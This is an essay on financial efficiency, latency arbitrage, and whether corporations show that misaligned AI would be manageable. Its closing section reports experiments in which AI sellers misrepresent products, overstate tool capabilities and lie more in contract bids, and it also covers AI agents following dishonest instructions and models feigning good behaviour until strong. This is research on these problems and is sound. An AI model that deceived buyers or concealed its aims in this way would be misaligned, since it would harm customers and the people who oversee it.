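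Philippon (2012), in *Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, sorts the services finance provides to the rest of the economy into three kinds: helping people make payments and manage their cash, moving money from savers to borrowers, which involves checking who is likely to repay, and producing information, such as prices. Many activities combine these services, and insurance also lets people share risks. The end use is obvious when a couple borrow to buy a house or a shipowner insures a cargo.

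It is harder to see how a share price serves people. Suppose a coffee company announces a new factory and its shares rise. Its managers learn that investors think the factory is a good idea, and the company can raise money for it more cheaply. A trader who corrects a wrong price may therefore help people who have never heard of the trader.

Some problems in finance, such as hidden charges on bank accounts and credit ratings that borrowers pay for, resemble problems in other industries. But trading on information has its own problem, because traders can earn far more from knowing something early than their knowledge is worth to everyone else.

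### Knowing something first

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, distinguished discovery from foreknowledge. Discovery means finding out something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as how to make a new alloy. Foreknowledge means learning early what everybody will learn anyway, such as next year's weather.

In his main example, everyone in a community has 100 units of corn now. Next year each will have 200 units if the year is good and 80 if it is bad. They can't store corn or plant more of it, but they can trade promises of next year's corn. A promise to deliver one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a promise to deliver one in a bad year costs 0.5. The bad-year promise costs more even though a bad year is less likely, because corn would be scarcer then.

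Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. They sell all 80 units of their bad-year corn for 40 units of today's corn, then trade those 40 for promises of 133 units of good-year corn. They end up with 333 units instead of 200. The harvest is no larger, so everyone else has 133 fewer units between them.

If the whole community had learned the news at once, nobody would have paid anything for bad-year corn, and everyone would have ended up with the same 200 units as before. Hirshleifer concluded that the community shouldn't pay anything for this information. But each member would pay a good deal to be the only one with it, and might hire a private weather forecaster to get it. The forecaster's time would be wasted for the community as a whole.

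Knowing the future is more useful when people can change what they produce. If everyone knows that the year will be good, they can plant for a good year. But Hirshleifer showed that someone who keeps the news secret may still plant for a bad year, knowing that the crop will fail, because other people will still pay more for promises of that crop.

Speculators do have a reason to spread the news once they have placed their bets, since they profit when prices move. This can do some good, because the news reaches people who are deciding what to plant, and some of them change their plans. So early information is useful to society if it arrives in time for somebody to act on it. A forecast a month before planting may be early enough, but correcting a price five millionths of a second sooner doesn't change what anyone plants.

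Hirshleifer also explained why people may spend too much on information when they disagree. Suppose it costs $100 to hold a horse race, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of winning $90 in bets wouldn't pay the $100 alone. But several owners, each sure that their own horse is the fastest, would share the cost.

It is still unclear how much of real trading resembles the horse race. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that some people want governments to subsidise gathering information, while others want to tax trades to discourage speculation. They write that the welfare effects of these policies remain largely unexplored.

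### A race for an outdated price

Latency arbitrage is probably the clearest case of advance knowledge that is worth a lot to its owner but doesn't benefit anyone else. It depends on how stock exchanges handle orders.

Someone who wants to sell shares at 11:02 may not find another saver who wants to buy them then. Market makers solve this by always offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The gap, called the spread, is their payment for being available. Most market makers are now computer programs.

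Suppose a share is worth £10.00 and a market maker is offering to sell it for £10.01. Then share prices jump in Chicago, and everybody's computers can work out that this share is now worth £10.07. The market maker's offer is now 6p too cheap. It sends the exchange a message withdrawing the offer, while five other firms send messages accepting it. The exchange deals with messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker's message arrives first only one time in six. Otherwise, one of the others buys the share for £10.01 and makes 6p.

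Traders have always been able to profit from knowing something others don't, but here one of them profits even though they all learn the same thing at the same time, because the exchange has to process someone's order first.

The market maker loses 5p per race on average. It could also have joined the racers instead, and would then have won one race in six, for an average of 1p. So it will go on making offers only if other investors pay it an extra 6p for every race. If there are ten ordinary trades for each race, it has to charge an extra 0.6p on each one. Investors who have never heard of the race therefore pay for all of it. (This is a simplified version of a model that Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim published in 2015.)

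Each firm also has a reason to get faster. A firm with a quicker cable will win every race until the others buy the same cable. Then each firm wins one race in six again, but they have all paid for a cable. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does what is best for itself and they all end up worse off. Firms have built microwave links between cities and rented space on the roofs of exchanges. In about a decade, they went from measuring time in thousandths of a second to millionths, and sometimes billionths.

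### What the losing orders revealed

For a long time, these races were hard to measure because ordinary market data include only orders that succeed. If five firms try to buy the same share and one gets it, the data show only that purchase.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) solved this problem in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get them the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, including those that failed. The record covered the shares of 350 large companies on 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages. The researchers looked for moments when at least two participants went for the same offer at practically the same time and at least one failed.

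"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found about one race a minute for each of the 100 largest companies. The winner typically beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the runner-up's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

Races made up about 22% of all trading in these 100 companies. The average race was worth only about £2, or half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can change). In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races and made 87% of the losing attempts, because they were competing mostly with each other.

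Race profits came to 0.0053% of the value of all other trading, while investors were paying a spread of only a little over 0.03%. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, saving somebody who buys £10,000 of shares about 50p. They conclude that ordinary households needn't worry about this, though it is a significant cost for large investors.

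They estimate that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. The estimate is quite rough because it extrapolates from nine weeks in London to the whole world. It also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, where similar races probably happen. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of futures trading in Chicago, finds that orders there often arrive within a few millionths of a second of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the exchange's public data can't confirm this because they leave out the losing orders.

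Only part of the $5 billion is waste. When a racing firm takes 6p from a market maker, the money only changes hands. The waste is in the cables, the special computer chips and the careers of the clever people who design them. In the simple model, competition drives firms to spend the whole prize on speed, so the waste is as large as the prize. Real firms presumably keep some of the prize as profit and pay some to the exchanges, which is another transfer.

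### Why exchanges keep the race going

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for perhaps a thousandth of a second, then carry out all the trades in that batch at a single price.

In the example, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw its offer before the auction. If it didn't, the five other firms would have to outbid each other for the share. A bid of £10.02 would lose to one of £10.03, and so on until the price was about £10.07. The market maker would then get what the share was worth, and a firm would gain nothing by being a millionth of a second faster than its rivals.

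*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), however, argues on theoretical grounds that batch auctions may be worse for traders overall than a continuous market that works well.

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why American exchanges may prefer not to offer batch auctions, even if the auctions would save investors money and exchanges compete for investors' business. Any share can trade on any American exchange, and an exchange is not allowed to complete a trade at a worse price than another exchange is showing. Investors can therefore switch exchanges with almost no effort, and competition has pushed trading fees down to about a hundredth of a cent per share.

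The exchanges make their money by selling faster access instead. Only Nasdaq can rent out space next to Nasdaq's computers, and a firm that wants to win races on Nasdaq needs that space. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million in 2015 from renting out this space and selling fast data. By 2022 this revenue had probably grown to well over $1 billion.

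An exchange that introduced batch auctions on its own could at first offer investors better prices, win most of the trading and charge a fee for it. But other exchanges could soon copy it, and competition would then drive its fee back to zero. By then, the income from selling speed would also be gone, so every exchange would be worse off than before. If exchanges expect their rivals to copy them quickly, they can all decide to keep the current system without discussing it.

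So investors' freedom to leave has made trading almost free, but it has also made it unprofitable to fix the part of the market that costs them more. This may be an example of the fruitless switching that worried Hirschman.

In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange, a small exchange that earned little from speed and so had little to lose, proposed a short delay to stop latency arbitrage. Larger exchanges objected strongly. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange later bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

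Budish and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage batch auctions without forcing every exchange to change. If regulators barred others from copying the first exchange to introduce them, a year or two of protection might be enough to persuade one to try. Large investors could also pay for a new exchange themselves, but each loses so little on a trade that none has much reason to organise one. The racing firms and the exchanges, by contrast, each have a great deal at stake.

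Batch auctions have done better in Europe. ESMA (2026), the European Union's markets regulator, reports that continuous trading declined between 2022 and 2025 while batch auctions and several other ways of trading grew. Better Finance (2026), an investors' group, cites ESMA figures showing that continuous trading on the main regulated exchanges fell from about 35% of turnover to 27%. Exchanges evidently will offer auctions in some circumstances. But much of the trading moved to auctions at the end of the day or to private deals with banks and trading firms. The batch auctions also run alongside continuous markets, where firms can still race to trade at outdated prices.

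### Two cents on the dollar

We can't conclude much about finance as a whole from latency arbitrage, because it is such a small part of the industry. In 2010 the American finance industry took in more than 8% of national income, or over a trillion dollars. Even if all $5 billion of race profits had gone to American firms, they would have made up less than half a percent of the industry's income.

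Philippon tried to measure whether the finance industry as a whole gives good value. He divided everything that finance earns from the rest of the economy by the total value of the loans, shares, deposits and other assets it looks after, and got about 2% a year. Roughly, if a borrower pays 6% interest, the saver who supplied the money gets 4% and the financial firms in between keep the other 2%.

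This cost has been around 2% for 130 years, which is surprising because computers have made it far cheaper to store and send information than it was in 1900, when bankers kept their records by hand. Philippon found that the cost of finance had risen since the 1970s and was higher than at the beginning of the twentieth century. He suggested that the savings from computers might have gone into zero-sum trading, in which one trader's gain is another's loss.

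Some of this could reflect a change in customers, since checking a new company or a poor household costs more than checking an established railway. Philippon adjusted for this, and the cost still rose. He acknowledges that his method has other limitations. It doesn't measure how informative prices are, so it may miss a benefit. It also counts every loan as useful output, including the mortgages that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis, so it may make finance look better than it was.

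Philippon's *Finance, productivity, and distribution*, written after the crisis, updated the figures and again put the cost at about 2%. It lists zero-sum trading as only one of several possible causes, along with poor regulation, barriers to new competitors, and advantages of size. Bazot's *Deregulation and Financial Intermediation Cost* (2023) compared 15 countries and found that the cost had fallen in most of them, especially where it was high in the 1970s, but had stagnated in the United States and Britain. Bazot suggests that these two countries had less left to deregulate and that competition there had weakened. If so, a good part of the 2% may be ordinary rent, which customers would pay less of if they had better alternatives.

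Cochrane (2013), a finance professor who generally trusts markets, thinks that critics should ask whether finance does its job well and whether some specific failure, including a failure of government, stops it from doing better, rather than whether it is too big. He points out that Americans spend more on transporting and selling goods than on making them, but few economists conclude that shops are too big. He worries more about a financial system prone to panics than about one that takes 8% of national income instead of 5%.

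Cochrane also suggests that finance grew because people wanted more of what it sells. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the cost per dollar stayed the same, since new technology usually makes things cheaper even when people want more of them.

His best evidence is that some financial services got much cheaper. In 1980 the average American fund that picked shares for its investors charged 2.19% a year, or $219 on a $10,000 investment. By 2007 it charged 1%. An index fund, which buys the whole market, might charge as little as 0.07%, or $7.

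Index funds let investors avoid the zero-sum game of picking shares. Taken together, funds that pick shares own roughly the whole market, so before fees they can't do much better than the market on average. A fund that picks well usually gains at another investor's expense. Cochrane cites an estimate by Kenneth French that investors in American shares gave up 0.67% a year between 1980 and 2006 by paying for active management. It took decades, but many of them noticed and moved to cheaper index funds.

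Fund managers who try to beat the market may still do some good, because their research helps keep prices accurate. Owners of index funds get this benefit without paying for it. If everybody bought only index funds, nobody would check whether a share was worth its price.

Competition hasn't brought down every fee. Many rich people and large institutions moved their money into hedge funds that charge around 2% a year and a fifth of any profits. Cochrane finds this puzzling, since these investors can afford good advice. In a later note, Philippon reports that as standard funds became cheaper, sellers pushed customers into more expensive ones, so the average fee didn't fall. This may be one reason Cochrane can point to falling prices while Philippon finds that the total cost hasn't changed.

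Computers also made trading itself cheaper, and even Aquilina and colleagues, who criticise the speed race, say the improvement is clear. Most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second, so the later investments in speed can't explain much of it.

### Does a trading program need customers?

A firm that trades its own money has no customers to lose, unlike a fund manager, who can lose them to an index fund by charging too much. In the blog essay *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed*, act65 (2025) uses this point to answer the claim that companies can't do too much harm because they depend on society. act65 argues that a trading bot "doesn't need customers" and can profit from chaos in the market where it trades.

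Programs that act as market makers earn money by serving investors. They earn the spread only when somebody accepts their price, and investors will trade with whoever offers a better one. Competition disciplines them at least as much as it does a café, because investors can compare prices instantly and switch over a fraction of a penny.

The argument works better for programs that win races. They still need capital, an exchange to trade on and somebody to trade with. The exchange earns fees and the program's owners earn profits, so both have reason to want the racing to continue. But the market maker on the other side of the trade would rather have withdrawn its offer. It can't turn the racing firm away, because its offers are open to everyone. It can only raise its prices, which other investors then have to pay.

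Racing firms therefore depend on people, but only indirectly. If investors stopped trading, there would be no market makers and no outdated offers to race for, so the market as a whole has to remain useful enough for people to keep trading. But a racing firm can't increase its own profits by making the market more useful. If it gave up racing out of concern for investors, other firms would win its races and investors would pay as much as before. Selection favours the fastest firms whether or not anybody benefits from their speed.

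In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026), Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of program in data on more than 8,000 American shares from 2010 to 2023. Public data don't identify fast traders, so the researchers trained a model on older Nasdaq records that do. They then estimated how much of each day's fast trading in a share came from firms making offers that others accepted, and how much came from firms accepting others' offers.

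Where fast traders made more of the offers, spreads were lower, by 28% for a typical increase (one standard deviation). Where they accepted more offers, spreads were 38% higher for an increase of the same size. Accepting an offer isn't always latency arbitrage, and fast traders choose where to trade, so Ibikunle and colleagues don't treat these figures as precise effects. But making and accepting offers do seem to affect investors in opposite ways.

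The essay's point about chaos is also partly right. Prices go out of date more often when they move a lot. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that race profits rose from about $5 billion in a normal year to about $7 billion in 2020, when the pandemic upset the markets. But Ibikunle and colleagues found that fast market makers seemed more helpful in that crisis. Although spreads widened for everyone, the link between fast market making and lower spreads became 28% stronger.

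One way to tell what a trading firm contributes is to imagine the market without it. Without market makers, somebody selling shares would have to wait for a buyer or accept a worse price. If two investors disagree about a coffee company and one sells shares to the other, one will gain what the other loses, and without the trade everyone else would lose only whatever it added to the accuracy of the price. If firms stopped racing each other to trade first, trading would become cheaper and some very good engineers could work on something else.

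These activities are hard to separate because the same firms do more than one of them. The six firms that won most of the London races also made 42% of the offers that racers accepted. A rule that ended fast trading would therefore also remove some of the best market makers. Batch auctions are meant to remove the reward for being first while letting these firms keep making offers.

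## Do companies show that misaligned AI would be manageable?

A trading firm can get rich from races that help nobody, and much larger companies have done much worse, yet the world has survived them. Some people find this reassuring about AI. For example, Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* describes corporations as "sociopaths" that have done great damage but also a great deal of good, because they compete by providing products and services. On this view, intelligent machines that compete for resources could turn out much the same.

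Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used companies more cautiously. She pointed out that the usual argument for an AI catastrophe also seems to apply to companies, and that it wrongly predicts a catastrophe from them. She didn't argue that AI will be safe because companies are.

### An argument that proves too much

The usual argument is about existential risk, meaning roughly the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In Grace's version it has three steps:

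1. AI systems that are more capable than the best humans will probably pursue goals. Such systems are useful, so people will want to build them, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it. A system whose choices conflict with one another also has a reason to become more consistent.
2. Their goals will probably be disastrous for people. Nobody knows how to specify everything humans care about, or how to make sure that training instils it. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more money, energy and control, so the system will come into conflict with everyone else who needs those things.
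3. Systems like this would be able to take control of the future from humans, either quickly or by gradually accumulating resources.

Grace then replaced "AI system" with "corporation". Companies pursue goals, at least roughly. Profit leaves out most of what people care about. A large company can do things that no individual can, and has far more money. The argument now implies that companies will probably ruin the future, which hardly anybody believes. Grace admits that a couple of details, such as the point about training, don't carry over, but she doesn't think the argument depends on them.

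So either we should be much more afraid of companies, or the argument leaves something out. Grace suggests that companies may be less dangerous because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or consistent enough. If any of these explanations is right, anyone making the argument about AI has to include it and show that AI systems differ from companies in that respect.

For companies, the third step looks weakest. A company that pursued profit without limit might well be disastrous if nobody could stop it, but somebody always could. The first step is also doubtful. Grace distinguishes systems that seize every opportunity to advance a goal from systems that merely push towards it. She imagines AI systems that try to increase Amazon's market share, more or less within the law. In her example, people buy an absurd amount, but killing everyone is never the best way to sell more.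 Companies that settle for good enough also push towards a goal without seizing every opportunity, and some AI systems may do the same.

### What might make AI different

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* lists many differences between the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote it some years before Grace's essay. Some of the company traits it lists exist because a company is a group of people, and an AI system needn't share them. Others come from the markets and laws around a company, which could also surround an AI system if people arrange it.

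**People can refuse.** A company can act only if some of its people cooperate. Arbital notes that even tobacco companies employ humans who might balk at being turned into paperclips, which is what the paperclip maximiser, a standard imaginary AI, does to everything it can reach. Executives may also refuse to commit a crime because they would go to prison while the company kept most of the proceeds.

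This restraint has limits, because a company can replace an employee who won't do the job. Stross compared employees to the cells of a body for this reason in the 2017 talk *Dude you broke the Future*. Tobacco companies found plenty of people willing to sell cigarettes. Refusal probably protects us best from acts that nearly everyone would find monstrous.

Current AI agents seem to provide less of this protection. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct human or machine agents on tasks in which cheating paid. When the instructions were blatantly dishonest, human agents fully complied only about 25 to 40% of the time, according to an interview in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat*. The AI models usually complied. Köbis and colleagues report that explicit prohibitions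 written for the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

Developers can train newer models to refuse more often, but the number of independent decisions also matters. Suppose that 100 employees have to know about a crime, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 63%. If 100 copies of one AI model all make the same decision, the chance is still 1%.

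**Companies are slow.** Hiring more staff lets a company do more work at once, but it can't make a single decision faster than a person can, and in practice meetings slow decisions down. This is a large part of why governments, which are also slow, can keep up with companies. AI agents already don't have this limit, except where they have to wait for a human's approval. Trading programs compete over millionths of a second, which shows how little time people could have to step in.

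**Companies can't copy their staff.** Starbucks has to recruit and train people for each new café, and they arrive with their own goals. Anyone with enough computing power can run another copy of an AI agent. Arbital suggests that copies might cooperate perfectly, which would remove the principal-agent problems that hold large companies back. But copies may not cooperate perfectly, because they can receive different instructions and build up different memories. Agents can already copy themselves, and the main limit is computing power, which others mostly own.

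**Companies aren't much cleverer than people at some tasks.** Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because they can divide up the work. Strategy is harder to divide. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. Arbital adds that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

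A calculation shows why adding people helps so little here. Suppose people's ideas for a business strategy score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a company always picks the best one. If the scores follow a bell curve and people think independently, the best of 10 ideas will score about 115 on average, the best of 100 about 125, and the best of 1,000 about 132. Real companies do worse, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and the boss may not recognise the best one.

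AI systems can find good ideas that people wouldn't recognise as good. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move commentators at first took for a mistake. A company full of Go players would probably have rejected that move. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, many minds working together, and better thinking. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* explains that companies come closest to the second kind, and only in a limited sense.

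Grace doubts that better thinking matters as much as this suggests, since humans are powerful mostly because they share what they learn and work together. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we shouldn't expect one AI system that is a bit cleverer than a person to overpower everyone. This seems right to me about one system, but I find it much less reassuring if there are a million of them.

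**Authorities can identify a company and hold it responsible.** It has a registered name, property that courts can seize, and directors who can go to prison. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a case in which AI agents could be harder to trace. A householder accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

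Arbel and colleagues propose to solve this with a new kind of company that humans would own and AI systems would run. The law would recognise its contracts and payments only if they carried the company's digital certificate, so a court could trace each one to the owners. An AI system needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, and it would hold them through the company. Paying damages would therefore interfere with its plans even if it didn't care about the law. This could work well for agents that have to acquire resources legally, but the threat of damages won't deter an agent that can take what it needs.

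**Companies need customers and workers.** The need for customers comes from markets, and it could apply to AI too. Most AI agents already depend on customers indirectly, because their developers need people to pay for them. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* suggests that people could track which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users, much as companies do. The need for workers depends more on technology. Companies employ people because machines can't do all the work, and AI agents are already doing some of it. A system that needed neither customers nor workers would have little in common with the companies we are used to.

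### Companies with armies

Some people draw the opposite lesson from companies, that humans have already built optimisers with the wrong goals and failed to control them. Kuipers (2012) thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small, and worried more about making corporations behave as responsible members of society. Chiang went further and treated the fear of AI as a distraction from the real danger, capitalism.

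Slate Star Codex objected that companies' resemblance to misaligned AI can't show that such AI would be manageable. Stars are in some sense the real fusion power plants, but people could still build one on Earth. If companies are already hard to control, that is a reason to worry more about AI.

The best evidence for this gloomier view comes from companies that didn't have to please the people they dealt with. England chartered its East India Company in 1600, and the Dutch Republic created its own in 1602. Each had a monopoly on its country's trade with Asia and eventually had its own army.

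The Dutch East India Company wanted all the nutmeg from the Banda Islands, then the world's main source of it, but the islanders kept selling to other buyers too. In 1621 the company conquered the islands and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. In an ordinary market, suppliers get a better price when they can sell to somebody else, but the company used force to take away that option.

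The English company defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect the province's taxes. It spent some of this money on Indian goods to sell in Europe, so Bengal was in effect paying for its own exports. A famine began in 1769. Warren Hastings, the company's governor, reported in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, but that the company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768. Historians still argue about the death toll. People in Bengal could not refuse to pay the company's taxes the way buyers in London could refuse to buy bad cloth.

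The company wasn't reliably aligned with its owners either. Its employees made private fortunes in India while the company itself ran short of money and asked the British government for a loan. Parliament attached conditions to the loan in 1773, and over the next sixty years it ended the company's trading monopolies. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year Britain took over its territories. So people did eventually refuse to obey the company, and the state was able to overrule it, but this took a century, and British rule in India continued.

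A defender of markets can fairly reply that these companies show what happens when governments give companies monopolies and armies. Adam Smith was a fierce critic of the East India Company. But this means the profit motive can't be credited for modern companies behaving better. They do so partly because they have to persuade people to trade with them, and partly because they don't have armies.

Governments, unlike companies, have armies, so they may be a better comparison. The largest risks from AI would presumably come from the most powerful systems, and the most powerful organisations humans have built are states such as the United States and China. Their record is much less comforting, since governments have killed millions of people and come close to nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system falsely indicated that American missiles were on their way. Luckily, the warning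 went to a person who could doubt it, the duty officer Stanislav Petrov, and he decided that it was a false alarm.

No government has ever ruled the whole world or lasted for ever, so the record of governments doesn't prove that misaligned optimisers end in catastrophe. But it does suggest that companies look manageable partly because governments have been strong enough to restrain them. No government would let Amazon keep nuclear weapons, for example, so we don't know how Amazon would behave if it had them.

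### Can the argument about AI be repaired?

Grace's substitution works because her version of the argument is about AI systems only somewhat more capable than the best humans, a standard that large companies arguably already meet. But people are unlikely to stop there, because they will want AI to do harder and harder things, such as curing diseases or beating a rival who also has AI. The third step could therefore be that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity.

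This version no longer applies to companies, which have no clear way of becoming more powerful than everyone else. Each employs a small fraction of humanity, and its people become harder to coordinate as it grows. Arbital also points out that companies deal with rivals, governments and trading partners whose people think as fast as their own.

The repaired argument is better, but it isn't conclusive. A modern soldier could terrorise a medieval town but couldn't conquer a modern country, because the country has soldiers too. Similarly, an AI system that could have overpowered everyone in 2022 might not get far in a world where many other capable systems work for people. This defence depends on those other systems staying loyal. Copies of one model might conspire more easily than humans do, and a system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. We can't judge how likely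 either is from the history of companies.

Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. I think the comparison with companies supports her doubt that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely more than it supports optimism. It shows that an optimiser can have the wrong goal and outperform any individual without destroying the world. But companies have been easier to control partly because they are slow and depend on human staff who may not cooperate. AI agents already lack much of both constraints, so anyone who expects AI to be just as manageable has to rely mainly on rivals, the law and the need for customers.

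## What happens when AI systems compete for customers?

A company that sells through AI agents still needs customers, and that need could restrain its agents much as it restrains its staff. But customers reward whatever persuades them, including false claims they can't check, and an AI system may find such claims faster than a shop assistant would. Researchers have started to test this, mostly in simulated markets.

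### Training a model on what sells

El and Zou (2025) trained two small AI models, Qwen and Llama, directly on what an audience liked. Each model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The paper's title, *Moloch's Bargain*, refers to an essay by Scott Alexander in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

In the sales task, El and Zou gave the seller model a description of an electronic product from Amazon, and it generated two pitches. A separate model simulated 20 buyers with different personalities, generating each buyer's choice of pitch and the reasons for it. El and Zou then trained the seller to write more like the majority's choice. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the buyers' comments. They did the same for campaign statements, with simulated voters, and for social media posts about news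 articles, with simulated readers. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

The paper's summary reports relative increases of 14.0% in deceptive marketing and 188.6% in social media disinformation, but most of the absolute rates are low. The table shows the share of messages that a judge model flagged, given as a range where the two kinds of training had different results.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
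|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27–1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41–2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97–7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87–30.01% | 23.02% | 24.45–24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97–4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53–6.64% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.69–1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24–1.37% |

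The judge was fairly strict. One post counted as disinformation because it put the deaths in a bombing at 80, when the article said at least 78. A misleading sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description never mentioned.

The summary also pairs each harm with a gain, but two of the three pairs mix results from different training runs. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% increase with a 14.0% rise in deception. The 6.3% means that a trained Llama won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. That result comes from the simpler training, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from the training that included buyers' comments. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures all come from the same run.

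It isn't clear that the models succeeded by becoming less honest. After training, Qwen won just over half of its sales contests, but its misleading pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13 or 15. Llama won over more social media readers while spreading less disinformation. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism again rose on average. Election disinformation didn't rise, and the models encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly less.

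People also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%) when El and Zou asked which of two pitches would make them more likely to buy. Lying can't explain much of the gain over 50%. Even if the 2.6% of pitches that were misleading had all won, when honest ones would have won half the time, they would have added only 1.3 percentage points. Most of the gain must have come from something that the judge didn't count as misrepresentation, such as livelier writing.

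The simulated buyers also never received the product, so the experiment most resembles a shop with no repeat customers. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on what they know and punish invented facts.

### Sellers that nobody trained to exaggerate

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) told unmodified commercial models to get chosen more often. The prompt did not include a request for honesty or a suggestion to exaggerate.

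The goods in this market were real software tools that an AI agent can pay to use when it needs data, such as a product's price or sales rank on Amazon. Tang and colleagues took ten tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from an online store and ran them all on the same products or accounts, so they knew which questions each tool could answer. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the 360 questions, and four couldn't answer any.

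Each tool had an AI seller that could rewrite the tool's 300-character description before each of 19 rounds. The seller saw a real sample of its tool's output, its rivals' descriptions, and how often buyers had picked each tool. The AI buyers saw only the descriptions.

All five seller models came to claim more than their tools could deliver, but some went much further than others. With Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the sellers, the final descriptions each promised at most 0.8 kinds of data that were missing from the seller's own sample. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, they promised 4.7 on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram. (Most of the researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini.)

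Mild exaggeration did buyers little harm. In 11 of the 16 markets with the more restrained sellers, buyers answered more of their questions than before, because fuller descriptions helped them identify the good tools. But the best tool often lost customers to other capable ones.

The Gemini sellers copied one another until their descriptions were nearly the same, and buyers mostly took whichever tool came first in a randomly ordered list. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate fell from almost 90% to about 30%, compared with 28% for picking at random. One tool, a database of sellers' contact details, couldn't answer any of the questions but won customers in rounds when its description presented it as a source of product data. This is close to Akerlof's market for lemons, except that buyers didn't leave the market.

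Adding one sentence to the sellers' instructions, asking them to claim only what their tools returned, made Gemini's exaggeration mild. This is an easy fix, but the vendor writes those instructions and may prefer to leave the sentence out.

Market discipline had little chance to work here. Buyers had no memory of earlier questions, so they couldn't avoid a tool that had already failed them. All ten sellers in each market also ran on the same model, so we don't know how restrained sellers would do against ones that exaggerate. If exaggeration wins sales, vendors might switch to the model that exaggerates most, which would spread its behaviour however honest the other models are.

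*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents learn from losing. In 50 scenarios, agents bid for a client's contract, and each had accurate information about its own abilities and costs. Afterwards, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The study tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Agents given no instructions about honesty won between 2% and 10% of contracts before this step and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of their sessions with at least one falsehood was already between 84% and 94%, and it rose only to between 90% and 98%. But the agents lied in more of their turns. GPT-5, for example, included a falsehood in 64% of its turns before the step and 78% after it.

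The paper's subtitle, "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins", is a little too strong. The agents may have won more often partly because they had learned to write better bids. Gemini won every contract after it was instructed to learn honest strategies, although the auditing model still found many lies in what it wrote. Deceptive strategies carried over better to nine new scenarios, where Qwen won every time with a deceptive strategy and two thirds of the time with an honest one. The client in these scenarios was another AI model that got no information about how the work turned out, so lying couldn't damage an agent's reputation.

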